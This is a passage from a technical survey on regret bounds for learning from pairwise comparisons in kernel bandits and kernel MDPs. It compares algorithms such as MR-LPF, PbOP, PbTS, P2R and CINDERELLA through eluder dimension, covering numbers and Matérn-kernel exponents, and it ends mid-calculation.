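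For kernels, replacing both complexity measures in GINOP's bound with Γ gives a main term of Γ√T, which is √Γ times the bound for MR-LPF. This replacement changes only logarithmic factors for the squared-exponential kernel. But for Matérn kernels, GINOP's theorem uses both measures at very fine resolutions, where they can be much larger than Γ(T). At ν = 2.5 and d = 2, the exponent of T in GINOP's bound then exceeds 1. MR-LPF therefore still has the strongest of these guarantees for Matérn kernels.

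### Experiments

Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB on three kinds of problem, with 60 runs each:

- They generated functions that satisfy the theory's assumptions by giving random values to 10 points between 0 and 1 and fitting a smooth curve. They used a squared-exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with ν = 1.5 and ν = 2.5.
- They used the Ackley function, a standard test with many local optima.
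- They recommended restaurants from a Yelp dataset with 275 restaurants, 20 users and 2,563 reviews. A language model's embedding of its reviews described each restaurant by 32 numbers, and the users' ratings served as f.

MR-LPF achieved lower average regret on all of them. Its regret stayed high during the early stages and dropped sharply at the end of each, when it eliminated poor choices.

The Yelp test shows that the method can handle realistic inputs, but it doesn't test the BTL model, because no one compared restaurants. The researchers derived the answers from users' ratings and estimated missing ratings from those of other users. The general bound for the squared-exponential kernel doesn't explain the result, because with 32 dimensions, log³³ T exceeds T until T is about 10⁷⁴. The information gain is much smaller here only because there are just 275 restaurants.

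Pásztor and colleagues had earlier tested six ways of choosing pairs on eight problems, including the same Yelp data. All six used the same confidence intervals, so any differences came from the choice of pairs. MaxMinLCB had the lowest regret on four problems. POP-BO's rule did best on two of the smoother functions and tied for best on a third. Comparing the most uncertain surviving pair, as LPbRL does, led to the highest regret on six problems and tied for the highest on a seventh. MR-LPF follows the same rule within each stage, so its better results probably come from narrower intervals, which let it eliminate poor choices sooner.

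GINOP performed about as well as MR-LPF and better than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB on the Ackley function over 2,000 rounds. The test had only 30 possible choices.

### Comparisons against numerical scores

The bound for MR-LPF also implies how many comparisons the learner needs to find a good choice. Setting √(Γ/T) equal to the target error ε gives order ε^(−(2 + d/ν)) comparisons for Matérn kernels. Halving the error therefore takes about 7 times as many comparisons when ν = 2.5 and d = 2, and 64 times as many when ν = 1.5 and d = 6.

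Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that learners who observe noisy scores need the same order of samples. In this setting, one-bit feedback therefore requires no more samples than numerical feedback, up to constant factors. The result for comparisons applies only beyond T₀.

The match supports the claim that MR-LPF is optimal but does not quite prove it. A learner that observes two scores can turn them into a comparison, and the comparison follows the BTL model if the noise in each score has a Gumbel distribution. Learning from comparisons therefore needs at least half as many samples as learning from scores with Gumbel noise. But the lower bound of Scarlett and colleagues assumes Gaussian noise, so Kayal and colleagues present the argument as informal.

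### A trajectory as a single choice

The same methods apply to whole trajectories if the learner can select the trajectory itself. This is possible in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) because a robot's starting state and actions determine everything that happens. The reward is an unknown function of a few features of the trajectory, such as a car's average speed and its smallest distance from other cars, and this function has a Gaussian-process prior. The kernel fixes the reward at zero for one reference point, since adding a constant to the reward would not change the comparisons.

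The robot asks a person to compare the pair of trajectories that should reveal the most about the reward function. This favours pairs for which the model cannot predict the answer but a person could answer confidently. Comparing a trajectory with itself would reveal nothing, so the robot never asks for that comparison.

In a user study, 10 people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot learned from comparisons of its shots, with speed and angle as the only features. The researchers trained three models on 15 answers each and tested them on five further questions per person.

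| Model and choice of questions | Correct predictions | Users' rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear reward, informative questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |

A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed and angle, so it cannot rank a target in the middle highest. The study is small, and Bıyık and colleagues prove no regret bound. A later version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), adds a method that searches only for the best trajectory. In simulations, this method came closest to the best trajectory when the robot could ask very few questions.

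The theory for single choices also covers comparisons of trajectories if total reward is a sum over steps. The kernel between two trajectories is then the sum of k over all pairs of steps, one from each trajectory. Comparing T pairs of trajectories gives at most as much information as 2HT measurements of single steps with noise variance λ/(2H), so for fixed H the information gain still grows like T^(1/β_p). With known, deterministic transitions and finitely many actions, MR-LPF's bound of order √(ΓT) therefore applies to action sequences. In practice, the obstacle is planning, because 5 actions and 10 steps give almost 10 million sequences and value iteration cannot find the most uncertain pair.

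### When random transitions pick the trajectory

When transitions are random, the learner can choose a policy but not the trajectory it produces. The kernel on pairs and the logistic regression still work because each answer still compares two trajectories the learner has observed, but the other steps of the argument fail.

MR-LPF's uncertainty bound requires the learner to observe the most uncertain pair, but the learner may be unable to produce it. In the garden, watering a dry bed leaves it dry one time in ten, so a trajectory in which this happens ten times in a row occurs once in 10 billion attempts.

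Searching for the best trajectory is also the wrong goal, because a worse policy can produce it by luck. Suppose that one season in 100 is ideal, and that not watering the bed earns 10 in an ideal season and 0 in any other. Watering always earns 1. The best trajectory is an ideal season without watering, but not watering earns only 0.1 on average. Eliminating inferior trajectories would remove every trajectory of the better policy, which is to water.

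Treating each policy as a single choice does not solve the problem, because luck can make the better policy lose most comparisons, as it can with PEPS. LPbRL's remedy relies on a finite grid of directions and, as written, does not apply to kernels. If the transitions are unknown, the learner must also estimate the value of future states from data. Pavlovic and colleagues call the size of the resulting class of value functions one of the main obstacles for kernel models.

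## General function classes and how far they reach kernels

Several theorems about comparisons of trajectories give serious reason to doubt that kernel MDPs were an open case until 2026. These theorems allow any class of rewards and transitions whose complexity is limited. One of their complexity measures is the eluder dimension, and Wu and Sun list RKHS functions among the classes for which it is small. If that is enough, Chen and colleagues had already covered kernel models in 2022.

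The theorems for general function classes cover kernel rewards if the kernel is smooth enough. For rougher kernels, the published regret bounds are too large to guarantee anything. Transitions are a bigger obstacle than rewards.

### Covering numbers, brackets and eluder dimension

The covering number N(ε) of a function class is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them at every input. The garden has four state-action pairs, each with an unknown reward between 0 and 1. Every possible reward is within 0.1 of one of the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so 5⁴ = 625 reward functions cover the class at ε = 0.1. Covering it at ε = 0.05 takes 10⁴ functions, but the natural logarithm of the number rises only from 6.4 to 9.2. For linear functions of d features, log N(ε) is of order d log(1/ε).

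The bracketing number counts pairs of functions instead. Each pair, called a bracket, has a lower and an upper function at most ω apart, and every function in the class must lie between the two functions of some pair. Shifting each of the 625 functions down by 0.1 and up by 0.1 gives 625 brackets of width 0.2. When distance is measured at the input where two functions differ most, as it is here, the two counts are nearly interchangeable.

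Eluder dimension measures how long a learner can keep meeting inputs whose values its past data do not settle. An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and g with

Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ≤ ε² but |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

The two functions nearly agree on all past inputs but still disagree at x. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of its predecessors, at some common scale of at least ε. In the garden, the eluder dimension is 4. Each new state-action pair is independent of the others because their rewards are unrelated, but a repeated pair is never independent because f and g already agree there to within ε. For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε).

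Regret proofs use both the covering number and the eluder dimension. The logarithm of the covering number determines how large the confidence set must be, because a larger covering number means there are more wrong functions to rule out. The eluder dimension limits how often functions still in the set can give very different predictions for the next comparison.

### PbOP: optimism without a reward function

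PbOP (Preference-based Optimistic Planning), the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, resembles LPbRL but does not assume linear scores, or even a reward. It assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is an unknown function from a known class. Each round goes like this:

1. The learner fits a preference function and a transition model to its past data by least squares.
2. It keeps every preference function whose predictions for the past pairs are close to those of the fitted one, and does the same for transition models.
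3. It measures its uncertainty about two trajectories by the largest disagreement between preference functions it has kept. For a state-action pair, it uses the largest disagreement between transition models about the average of any function of the next state with values between 0 and 1.
4. It keeps the policies that no other policy beats by more than the uncertainty, and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain.

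A learner that observes rewards can restrict step 3 to its current estimate of future value. Chen and colleagues argue that a learner with only comparisons has no such estimate, so they use the function of the next state on which the models disagree most.

Let D and N be the eluder dimension and covering number of the preference functions, and D′ and N′ those of the transition models, all at scale 1/T. Ignoring logarithms of T, regret is at most of order

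√(T D log N) + √(H T D′ log N′).

In the linear case, D and log N are both of order d, so the preference term is d√T. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the linear result except for a factor of √H in the transition term.

Chen and colleagues, however, use "linear" in a narrower sense than in a linear MDP. They use linear mixture models, in which the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is ψ(s, a, s′)·θ. The features ψ of the whole transition are known, so only the d numbers in θ are unknown, whereas a linear MDP has an unknown vector μ(s′) for every next state.

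The regret in this theorem also measures success in comparisons, not reward. As with PEPS, a policy with a higher mean reward can lose most comparisons when transitions are random, and PbOP would then favor the one with the lower mean reward. Like LPbRL, PbOP has to search the whole set of policies.

### PbTS: posterior sampling for general classes

Wu and Sun's PbTS (Preference-based Thompson Sampling) measures regret in reward and plans for only one model at a time. In each round, the learner draws a reward function and a transition model from its posterior, finds the best policy for them, and compares that policy with the previous round's. It uses PR-LSVI's rule, with threshold ε, to decide when to ask for a comparison.

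The bound uses a variant of the eluder dimension that adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Call it D₁ for differences in total reward between two trajectories and D₁′ for transitions. With N and N′ now standing for bracketing numbers, Theorem 5.4 bounds the Bayesian regret by a quantity of order

εT + H² D₁′ √(T log N′) + κ D₁ √(T log N).

D₁ is at most the usual eluder dimension, but it appears outside the square root, so the last term is of order κd^(3/2)√T when rewards are linear.

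The bound is Bayesian, so it gives no guarantee for any particular MDP. Choosing a prior is also awkward for kernels. The natural candidate is a Gaussian process with the same kernel, but Pavlovic and colleagues point out that for Matérn kernels its samples lie outside the RKHS with probability 1.

Wu and Sun assume an oracle that computes the posterior. They note that earlier work approximated such posteriors by bootstrapping (refitting models to resampled data), an approach that performed well on standard benchmarks.

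### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, ask whether preference-based learning needs its own algorithms at all. Their interface, P2R, sits between a person and any algorithm that learns from rewards. It records one trajectory τ₀ at the start. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R does one of two things:

- If all the reward functions that fit the past answers roughly agree on the gap between τ and τ₀, it returns that gap without asking anyone.
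- Otherwise, it asks for m comparisons of τ with τ₀, converts the share of wins into a reward difference with the inverse link function, and discards the reward functions that do not fit.

The eluder dimension D limits how often the second case can occur. If the algorithm tolerates reward errors of some size g, it needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards. It uses on the order of D²κ²/g² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

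The weak point is m, the number of independent answers the theorem requires to the same question. It is of order Dκ²/g². Suppose people compare single state-action pairs in a tabular MDP with 50 such pairs, H = 10 and a target error of 1. Then D is 50, g is about 0.1 and κ is about 5, so m is more than 100,000 even without constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that one person would judge copies of the same two items independently.

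The paper also gives a direct algorithm, P-OMLE, which compares each new trajectory with a fixed one and picks the policy with the highest plausible advantage over it. Its regret from learning the rewards is of order Hκ√(T D log|R|), where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and D is the eluder dimension at scale 1/√T. The theorem assumes that |R| is finite.

### Several imperfect sources

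In practice, answers may come from several people or programs, none of which follows the assumed preference model exactly. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the learner receives M answers per round. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over T rounds. The learner compares its policy with a fixed reference policy, and regret measures how much less often the learner's policy beats the reference than the best policy would.

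With known transitions, their algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring factors other than T, M and ω, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, because errors in those do the most damage. Treating all answers as unbiased can lead to regret of order ω√T. With a million rounds, four sources and ω = 100, the two rates are 600 and 100,000.

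Sublinear regret still requires the sources to become accurate on average. If a source is wrong by one percentage point in every round, ω is 0.01T, so the bound is linear in T.

For d-dimensional linear scores and known transitions, regret is of order d√(T/M) + dω. If the learner must also estimate a linear mixture model with d′ features, the bound gains the terms Hd′ω and Hd′^(3/2)√T. More sources do not reduce the Hd′^(3/2)√T term, because they all compare the same two trajectories and provide no additional information about the transitions.

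The bound for general classes has the same structure as PbOP's, with D log N divided by M. It also multiplies ω by the sum of the two eluder dimensions. This is harmless in the linear case but not for kernels, where these dimensions can grow with T.

### Putting a Matérn kernel into the bounds

Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension*, showed that the eluder dimension of an RKHS ball is, up to logarithms, the number of observations at which information gain stops growing in proportion to the data. Suppose the functions have norm at most S, and set λ = ε²/(4S²). Observing an input that is ε-independent of its predecessors then adds at least log(3/2) to log det(I + K/λ), which is twice the information gain. After n such inputs, this quantity is at least n log(3/2). But for a Matérn kernel it grows only like (n/λ)^(1/β_p),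 with β_p = 2ν/d + 1 as before. Both can hold only while n is at most of order

(S/ε)^(2/(β_p − 1)) = (S/ε)^(d/ν).

Sequences about this long exist. A function in the RKHS can be zero at the earlier inputs and still rise above ε at a new one, as long as the inputs are far enough apart for its norm to stay within the limit. When ε is smaller, the function needs only a lower bump at the new input. That bump can be narrower without exceeding the norm limit, so more inputs fit.

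The theorems use the eluder dimension at a scale ε that shrinks with T. Ignoring constants, for ν = 2.5 and d = 2, the eluder dimension is about 6 at ε = 0.1, which supports Wu and Sun's description of it as small, but about 63,000 at ε = 10⁻⁶. For ν = 1.5 and d = 6, it is about 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and 10²⁴ at ε = 10⁻⁶.

Huang and colleagues quote a bound of the same order for the logarithm of the covering number, (S/ε)^(2/(β_p − 1)). The table below substitutes both rates into the preference terms of the regret bounds, treating H and κ as constants. This assumes that P-OMLE's theorem extends to infinite classes, with |R| replaced by a covering number at scale 1/T.

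| Bound | Exponent of T, ν = 2.5, d = 2 | Exponent of T, ν = 2.5, d = 1 | Sublinear if |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbOP | 1.3 | 0.9 | β_p > 5 |
| P-OMLE | 1.1 | 0.8 | β_p > 4 |
| PbTS | 1.7 | 1.1 | β_p > 7 |

The sharper covering rate used for POP-BO in the previous section lowers the three thresholds to about 4.6, 3.4 and 6.7. For the squared-exponential kernel, both measures grow only as powers of log T, so all three preference terms are of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

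Exponents above 1 do not show that the problem is hard. For single choices, MR-LPF has sublinear regret with every Matérn kernel, including those for which these bounds are useless. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) also cites several works in which eluder-dimension guarantees are too loose to capture how much data a learner needs.

Much of the looseness comes from the scale 1/T. Disagreements smaller than α can add at most about αT to regret, so a proof can ignore them and use the eluder dimension at scale α instead. A coarser cover similarly reduces log N at the cost of a larger approximation error. Choosing both scales to balance these costs changes the exponent in PbOP's preference term to

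1 − (β_p − 1)² / (2β_p(β_p + 1)),

which is below 1 for every β_p above 1. It is 0.80 for ν = 2.5 and d = 2, where α is about 0.06 after a million rounds. Pavlovic and colleagues prove the same exponent for their kernel algorithm, although they also have to learn the transitions. The retuned bound for PbOP is only a calculation, and it leaves the policy search and the different definition of regret unchanged.

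Huang and colleagues found a similar effect of scale when they applied two bounds for learners that observe rewards to kernels. With d = 2, the bound based on information gain is sublinear when β_p is above 4. The bound based on eluder dimension uses a scale of about 1/T⁵ and, by their formula, requires β_p above about 36 to be sublinear.

The P2R reduction aims for a policy within a fixed error of the best, so it avoids a scale that shrinks with T. For any Matérn kernel, the number of comparisons is then a power of 1/g. But P2R still needs a reward-based algorithm for the same MDP. If people compare single state-action pairs, an algorithm for ordinary rewards is enough, and Pavlovic and colleagues cite a 2024 algorithm by Maran and colleagues with sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels. Combining that algorithm with P2R suggests that comparisons of state-action pairs are enough to find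 a near-optimal policy. If people compare whole trajectories, the underlying algorithm must learn from one number per episode. The algorithms by Efroni and colleagues and by Cassel and colleagues do this only for tabular and linear MDPs.

### Why the transition terms fail

The transition terms have a more basic problem, which appears even in a linear MDP with three features. Suppose the next moisture level of a healthy garden bed can have any distribution between 0 and 1, and let vᵢ be the i-th binary digit of that level. Under a uniform distribution, every vᵢ averages 0.5. If a model instead makes levels with vᵢ = 1 three times as likely as those with vᵢ = 0, then vᵢ averages 0.75, but every other digit still averages 0.5.

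Data on the first i − 1 digits therefore give no information about digit i, and the sequence is infinite. PbOP's eluder dimension for transitions covers every function of the next state, so it is infinite at any scale below 0.25, and so is the regret bound. The same example works in a kernel MDP if the norm bound is large enough, because the definition requires the transition density to be smooth in the current state and action but not in the next state.

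In PbTS, the eluder dimension for transitions treats only the state-action pair as an input, so it stays finite here. The bracketing number is infinite, because any two of the models above have densities that differ by 1 at some moisture levels, so no bracket narrower than 1 can contain both.

Theorem 5.4 also sets the width of these brackets to 1/(HT|S|), where |S| is the number of states, so the width has no meaning when there are infinitely many states. The factor |S| appears because the proof sums the bracket's error over all next states. If the states fill a region of volume 1 and the model uses densities, an integral could replace the sum and remove the factor, but the number of brackets would still be infinite.

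A stronger assumption avoids both problems. It requires the transition density to be a single function of the state, action and next state, with bounded norm in the RKHS of a known kernel on all three. This excludes the digit models beyond some i, because their densities oscillate too quickly. Substituting this class into PbOP's theorem suggests that regret, which PbOP defines in terms of winning comparisons, is sublinear when ν is more than twice the total number of inputs. The garden has three inputs (current moisture, amount of water and next moisture), so the condition is ν > 6.

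Pavlovic and colleagues' definition of kernel MDPs does not include this assumption. But value iteration needs the averages of only the value functions it computes, not of every function of the next state.

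## Why the linear-MDP proof fails with kernels

PR-LSVI's proof controls errors only for the value functions that value iteration can compute. These form a small class in a linear MDP but can form a far larger one in a kernel MDP. Learners that observe every reward have the same problem. *Local Linearity* (Maran, Papini and colleagues, 2024) contains the first published regret bound for such learners that is sublinear for every Matérn kernel. The table shows who first proved sublinear regret in each setting.

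| Model | Learner observes every reward | Learner receives comparisons of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Jin and colleagues, 2019 | Wu and Sun, 2023 |
| Kernel MDP, every Matérn kernel | Maran and colleagues, 2024 | Pavlovic and colleagues, 2026 |

Pacchiano et al. and Chen et al. had earlier bounds for comparisons with linear scores, but not for linear MDPs with unknown transitions. The 2024 entry also needs qualifying, because Maran et al. list a 2019 algorithm by Song and Sun whose regret in kernel MDPs is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which is sublinear for every input dimension d. (T counts episodes when the learner observes rewards.) That algorithm relies only on nearby state-action pairs having similar values, which a Matérn kernel with ν above 1 guarantees. For ν between 1 and 2, its exponent is smaller than that of the 2024 result. The 2024 result also covers rougher kernels,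 and its bound improves as ν grows.

### A target that depends on the data

At each step, value iteration needs the average of V(s′), the value of the random next state s′. The learner estimates this average by kernel ridge regression, the kernel form of regularised least squares. The average is smooth even when V is not. Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2023) note in *Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds* that the reward plus the average of any V between 0 and H has norm at most H + 1. If the learner had fixed V in advance, a standard confidence bound with width of order √Γ(T) would apply.

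But the learner computes V from the same transitions, so V can fit their random outcomes. Suppose the garden machine has watered the bed 100 times and recorded 100 different moisture levels afterwards. A function that equals 1 at exactly those levels and 0 elsewhere averages 1 over the data. Its true average is 0, because moisture is continuous and the probability of getting exactly one of those levels again is 0. Value iteration doesn't produce functions this extreme, but the proof still has to limit how closely V can fit the random outcomes.

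The usual tool is a cover of all the value functions the learner might compute, with covering number N(ε). The cover doesn't depend on the data, so the standard bound applies to each function in it. The bound must then hold for all N(ε) functions at once, and replacing V with the nearest function in the cover adds a further error. Leaving out H, constants and logarithms, the width becomes

√(Γ(T) + log N(ε)) + ε√T.

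Chowdhury and Oliveira avoided the cover in 2023 by assuming that every optimistic value function has a bounded RKHS norm. Vakili considers this assumption, "optimistic closure", unrealistic. One reason to agree is that the maximum over actions in V produces kinks. With one-dimensional inputs, a function with a kink has infinite norm under every Matérn kernel with ν ≥ 1.

### Counting value functions

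In the linear proof, each value function is the largest value over actions of

φ(s, a)·w + b√(φ(s, a)ᵀCφ(s, a)),

clipped to a fixed range. The first term is the fitted value, with d weights in w. The second is an exploration bonus, with a multiplier b and a d × d matrix C that records the learner's uncertainty. PR-LSVI uses noise instead of a bonus, but its truncation rule depends on the same kind of matrix. Describing each of these roughly d² numbers accurately enough takes a factor of order log(1/ε), so log N(ε) is of order d² log(1/ε).

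The learner can therefore set ε = 1/T, which adds only a factor logarithmic in T. The width is of order d, and multiplying it by the usual √(dT) gives the d^(3/2)√T in the bound of Jin and colleagues.

For kernels, Pavlovic and colleagues use the bound

log N(ε) ≲ (R/ε)^(2/(β_p − 1)) + (b/(ε√λ))^(4/(β_p − 1)),

where R bounds the norm of the fitted part and λ is the regularisation parameter of the regression. The exponents come from the number of features that matter at accuracy ε. If the learner keeps the first m eigenfeatures of a function of norm 1, it misses at most about m^(−(β_p − 1)/2), so it needs about m = ε^(−2/(β_p − 1)) of them. The fitted part then has m weights, and the matrix has m² entries. The kernel bound is thus the linear one with d replaced by a number that grows as ε shrinks.

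The table gives the larger term of the bound with R = b = λ = 1. It covers the two kernels from earlier sections, one with β_p = 3.5 (ν = 2.5, d = 2) and one with β_p = 1.5 (ν = 1.5, d = 6).

| ε | Linear model with 50 features | Kernel, β_p = 3.5 | Kernel, β_p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,800 | 40 | 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 11,500 | 1,600 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 34,500 | 4 × 10⁹ | 10⁴⁸ |

At ε = 0.1, the smoother kernel has a smaller class than the linear model. But after a million rounds, this ε adds ε√T = 100 to the width, while √Γ(T) is only about 7 for this kernel. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ makes ε√T negligible but raises √(log N) to about 63,000. The best compromise is near ε = 0.02, where ε√T and √(log N) are each about 22. For β_p = 1.5, both terms are about 250 at the best choice of ε.

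The covering problem arises only for kernels whose eigenvalues decay polynomially, such as the Matérn family. For the squared-exponential kernel, log N(ε) grows only like a power of log(1/ε), so the learner can still choose a tiny ε.

### How the norm and the bonus enlarge the class

The table sets R and b to 1, but both can grow with T. Their growth hardly matters in a linear MDP, where they appear inside a logarithm, but in a kernel MDP log N(ε) contains powers of R and b.

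The true reward and expected future value have a total norm of at most H + 1, but noise in the data can give a fitted function a larger norm. Vakili and Olkhovskaya bound this norm by a quantity of order H√Γ(T) for a fixed λ. After a million episodes, √Γ(T) is about 7 for β_p = 3.5 and 100 for β_p = 1.5. Including this factor in the norm bound multiplies the first term of log N(ε) by about 5 for the smoother kernel and by 100⁴ = 10⁸ for the rougher one.

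Comparisons make the norm of the reward estimate harder to control. Pavlovic and colleagues bound this norm by a quantity of order √(κΓ/τ), where τ is the regularisation parameter of the logistic regression and Γ is now the information gain for differences between trajectories. With H = 10, √κ is 148. A larger τ shrinks the estimate but also biases it towards zero.

The bonus causes a circular problem. Its multiplier b must be at least as large as the confidence width, which includes √(log N(ε)), and log N(ε) itself increases with b. With λ = 1, the second term of the bound requires

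b ≥ (b/ε)^(2/(β_p − 1)).

If β_p is above 3, the smallest solution is b = ε^(−2/(β_p − 3)). For β_p = 3.5 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000, although the width implied by the table is only √40, or about 6. If β_p is 3 or less and ε is below 1, no b of at least 1 satisfies the condition. A wider bonus enlarges the class so much that the proof requires a still wider bonus. This rules out the argument with a fixed λ, and Pavlovic and colleagues instead let λ grow with T.

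### Kernel models with observed rewards

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret bounds for value iteration with general kernels. Their algorithm, KOVI, adds a bonus to kernel ridge regression and has regret of order

H²√((Γ(T) + log N(ε)) Γ(T) T), with ε = H/T.

The paper's conclusion describes this regret as sublinear, of order √T times a measure of the function class's complexity. That is correct up to logarithmic factors for the squared-exponential kernel, but for a Matérn kernel the complexity measure grows with T.

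Later papers disagree about which Matérn kernels give KOVI a sublinear regret bound. Vakili and Olkhovskaya quote an exponent that includes the term 2/(β_p − 3), which is the circular bonus at ε = 1/T. With d = 2, their formula is sublinear only if ν is above about 7.6, even under the most favourable assumption about the eigenfunctions. Maran and colleagues list the regret as T^((ν + 3d/2)/(2ν + d)), which is sublinear when ν > d/2, or ν > 1 for d = 2. That expression equals Γ(T)√T, so it appears to leave out the covering number.

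Vakili and Olkhovskaya tried to remove the problem by splitting the space of state-action pairs into cubes. Their algorithm, π-KRVI, fits a separate regression in each cube and splits a cube along every side once the cube has enough data. For ν = 2.5, a cube with side 1/2 splits after about 32 visits, and one with side 1/4 after about 1,000. The eigenvalues of a Matérn kernel shrink with the size of the cube, so the information gain within each cube stays of order log T. The paper reports regret of order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), which would match the best possible rate for single choices.

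Maran and colleagues found a gap in Vakili and Olkhovskaya's covering argument. For the regression in one cube, Vakili and Olkhovskaya cover only the value functions restricted to that cube, but the regression uses the value of the next state, which can be in any cube. If a cube contains moisture levels from 0.2 to 0.3, watering may raise the level to 0.7, so the cover must also include the value function at 0.7.

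They also test the argument on a tabular MDP, where each cube would contain a single state-action pair. The same reasoning would then give the optimal regret of order √(SAT) almost immediately. But researchers already knew that this shortcut is invalid, and Azar and colleagues needed a different proof in 2017 to reach that rate.

The gap matters most for rough kernels. There are about T^(1/β_p) cubes, and if each adds a term of order log T, then log N is of order T^(1/β_p) instead of log T. By this crude estimate, the exponent of T in the regret bound rises from 0.64 to 0.79 for β_p = 3.5, and from 0.83 to 1.17 for β_p = 1.5.

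Vakili, one of the original authors, accepts the objection in a 2026 paper with Pavlovic and colleagues, where they write that it is unclear how to repair the proof. In June 2024 he had posed as an open problem whether any algorithm has sublinear regret in this setting, without citing the 2023 theorem.

### A sublinear bound and its cost

The algorithm of Maran and colleagues, CINDERELLA, also uses cubes, but its proof covers value functions over the whole space. In each cube it approximates the values by a polynomial. For ν = 2.5 and d = 2, this is a quadratic in two variables with six coefficients. In a cube with side ρ the approximation error is of order ρ^ν, so with N cubes the regret is of order

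N√T + ρ^ν T,

leaving out H and the number of coefficients per cube.

The second term does not grow with N, which is the main improvement. One could instead combine the polynomials of all cubes into a single long feature vector and use ELEANOR, an earlier algorithm for approximately linear problems. The approximation error would then become √N ρ^ν T. For a rough kernel, smaller cubes would increase N faster than they reduced ρ^ν. Fitting the cubes separately avoids this, and the best choice of ρ gives regret of order

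T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)),

which is sublinear for every ν and d. The exponent is 0.72 for ν = 2.5 and d = 2, and 0.90 for ν = 1.5 and d = 6. For single choices, MR-LPF has exponents of 0.64 and 0.83.

Maran and colleagues attribute the gap to the cover. They leave open whether a more refined proof could avoid it, as Azar and colleagues did in the tabular case. If so, the dependence on T would be no worse for kernel MDPs than for single choices; if not, planning over several steps would be inherently harder statistically.

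When total rewards are at most 1, the bound also includes the term H^((2ν+2d)/ν), which does not depend on T. For ν = 1.5, d = 6 and H = 10, this term is 10¹⁰.

CINDERELLA's running time is a more serious limitation. In every episode, it has to choose the coefficients for all cubes and steps jointly, which is a non-convex problem. Pavlovic and colleagues cite a running time of order T^(1.5 × number of coefficients) for a grid search. With a million episodes, H = 10, ν = 2.5 and d = 2, each step has about 22 cubes with six coefficients each, which makes about 1,320 coefficients over all ten steps. The search would take more than 10^11,000 operations. The theorem therefore shows that the data are sufficient, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm for learning from them.

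### Why splitting fails for trajectory comparisons

A learner that observes every reward can assign each one to the cube where it occurred. A comparison gives one bit about 2H state-action pairs, which may lie in many different cubes. The learner can't assign that bit to a single cube, so it has to fit the rewards of all cubes together. This joint fit uses the long feature vector again, and the vector's approximation error grows with the number of cubes.

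Random transitions make exploration harder too. With observed rewards, the learner can add a bonus based on the uncertainty of the cube it is in. With comparisons, it would need a bonus for the whole trajectory, but it does not know in advance which cubes the trajectory will visit. For example, it may choose a policy to explore dry conditions, but the bed may turn damp at the first step.

Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that methods based on splitting are incompatible with feedback on trajectories. This is a judgement about existing techniques, and they don't prove that splitting can't work. The learner still observes every transition separately, so splitting might help with learning the transitions. But the regression for transitions predicts future values, which include reward estimates from the whole space.

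### Gaussian-process noise is too rough

The natural kernel version of PR-LSVI replaces its noise vector with a random function from a Gaussian process. In terms of the kernel's eigenvalues γₘ and eigenfunctions φₘ, a draw from the prior is

f = Σ ξₘ√γₘ φₘ,

where the ξₘ are independent standard normal variables.

The squared norm of f in the RKHS is Σ ξₘ², and each term adds 1 on average. The sum is therefore about d with d features, and infinite with probability 1 with infinitely many. The values of f still remain moderate, because the shrinking eigenvalues γₘ damp the later terms. At any input z, the variance of f(z) is Σ γₘφₘ(z)² = k(z, z), which is 1 for the kernels here. The draws are therefore functions with finite values, but they are too rough to belong to the RKHS.

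More data doesn't solve this, because T comparisons reduce the noise in at most T directions and leave the variance unchanged in infinitely many others. So no finite R covers the noisy reward estimates, and the bound on log N(ε) does not apply to them.

One possible remedy is to use a rougher Matérn space that contains the noise. Its smoothness ν′ must be below ν − d/2. For ν = 2.5 and d = 2, ν′ must be below 1.5, which raises the exponent in the first term of log N(ε) from 0.8 to more than 1.33. At ε = 0.01, that term increases from about 40 to more than 460. When β_p is below 2, as with ν = 1.5 and d = 6, ν − d/2 is negative, so no Matérn space contains the noise.

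Pavlovic and colleagues point out that posterior sampling for single choices avoids this difficulty because its analysis needs only a bound on the size of the noise at each input. In value iteration, the noisy function becomes part of the regression target at the previous step, so the proof must also limit how many shapes that function can take. Their proof covers the noise without requiring it to lie in an RKHS.

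### Keeping finitely many features

A simpler approach is to keep only the first D eigenfeatures and run PR-LSVI as if the MDP were linear. The noise then has D dimensions and a finite norm, and the covering number is that of a linear model. But the discarded features leave an error of order D^(−(β_p − 1)/2), which the learner's estimates can amplify.

What follows is a heuristic calculation, not a theorem. Wu and Sun assume exact linearity, and the truncated transition "probabilities" may be negative or fail to add up to 1. Suppose the regret from the discarded features is D times their error in every round. It is then of order

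D × D^(−(β_p − 1)/2) × T = D^((3 − β_p)/2) T.

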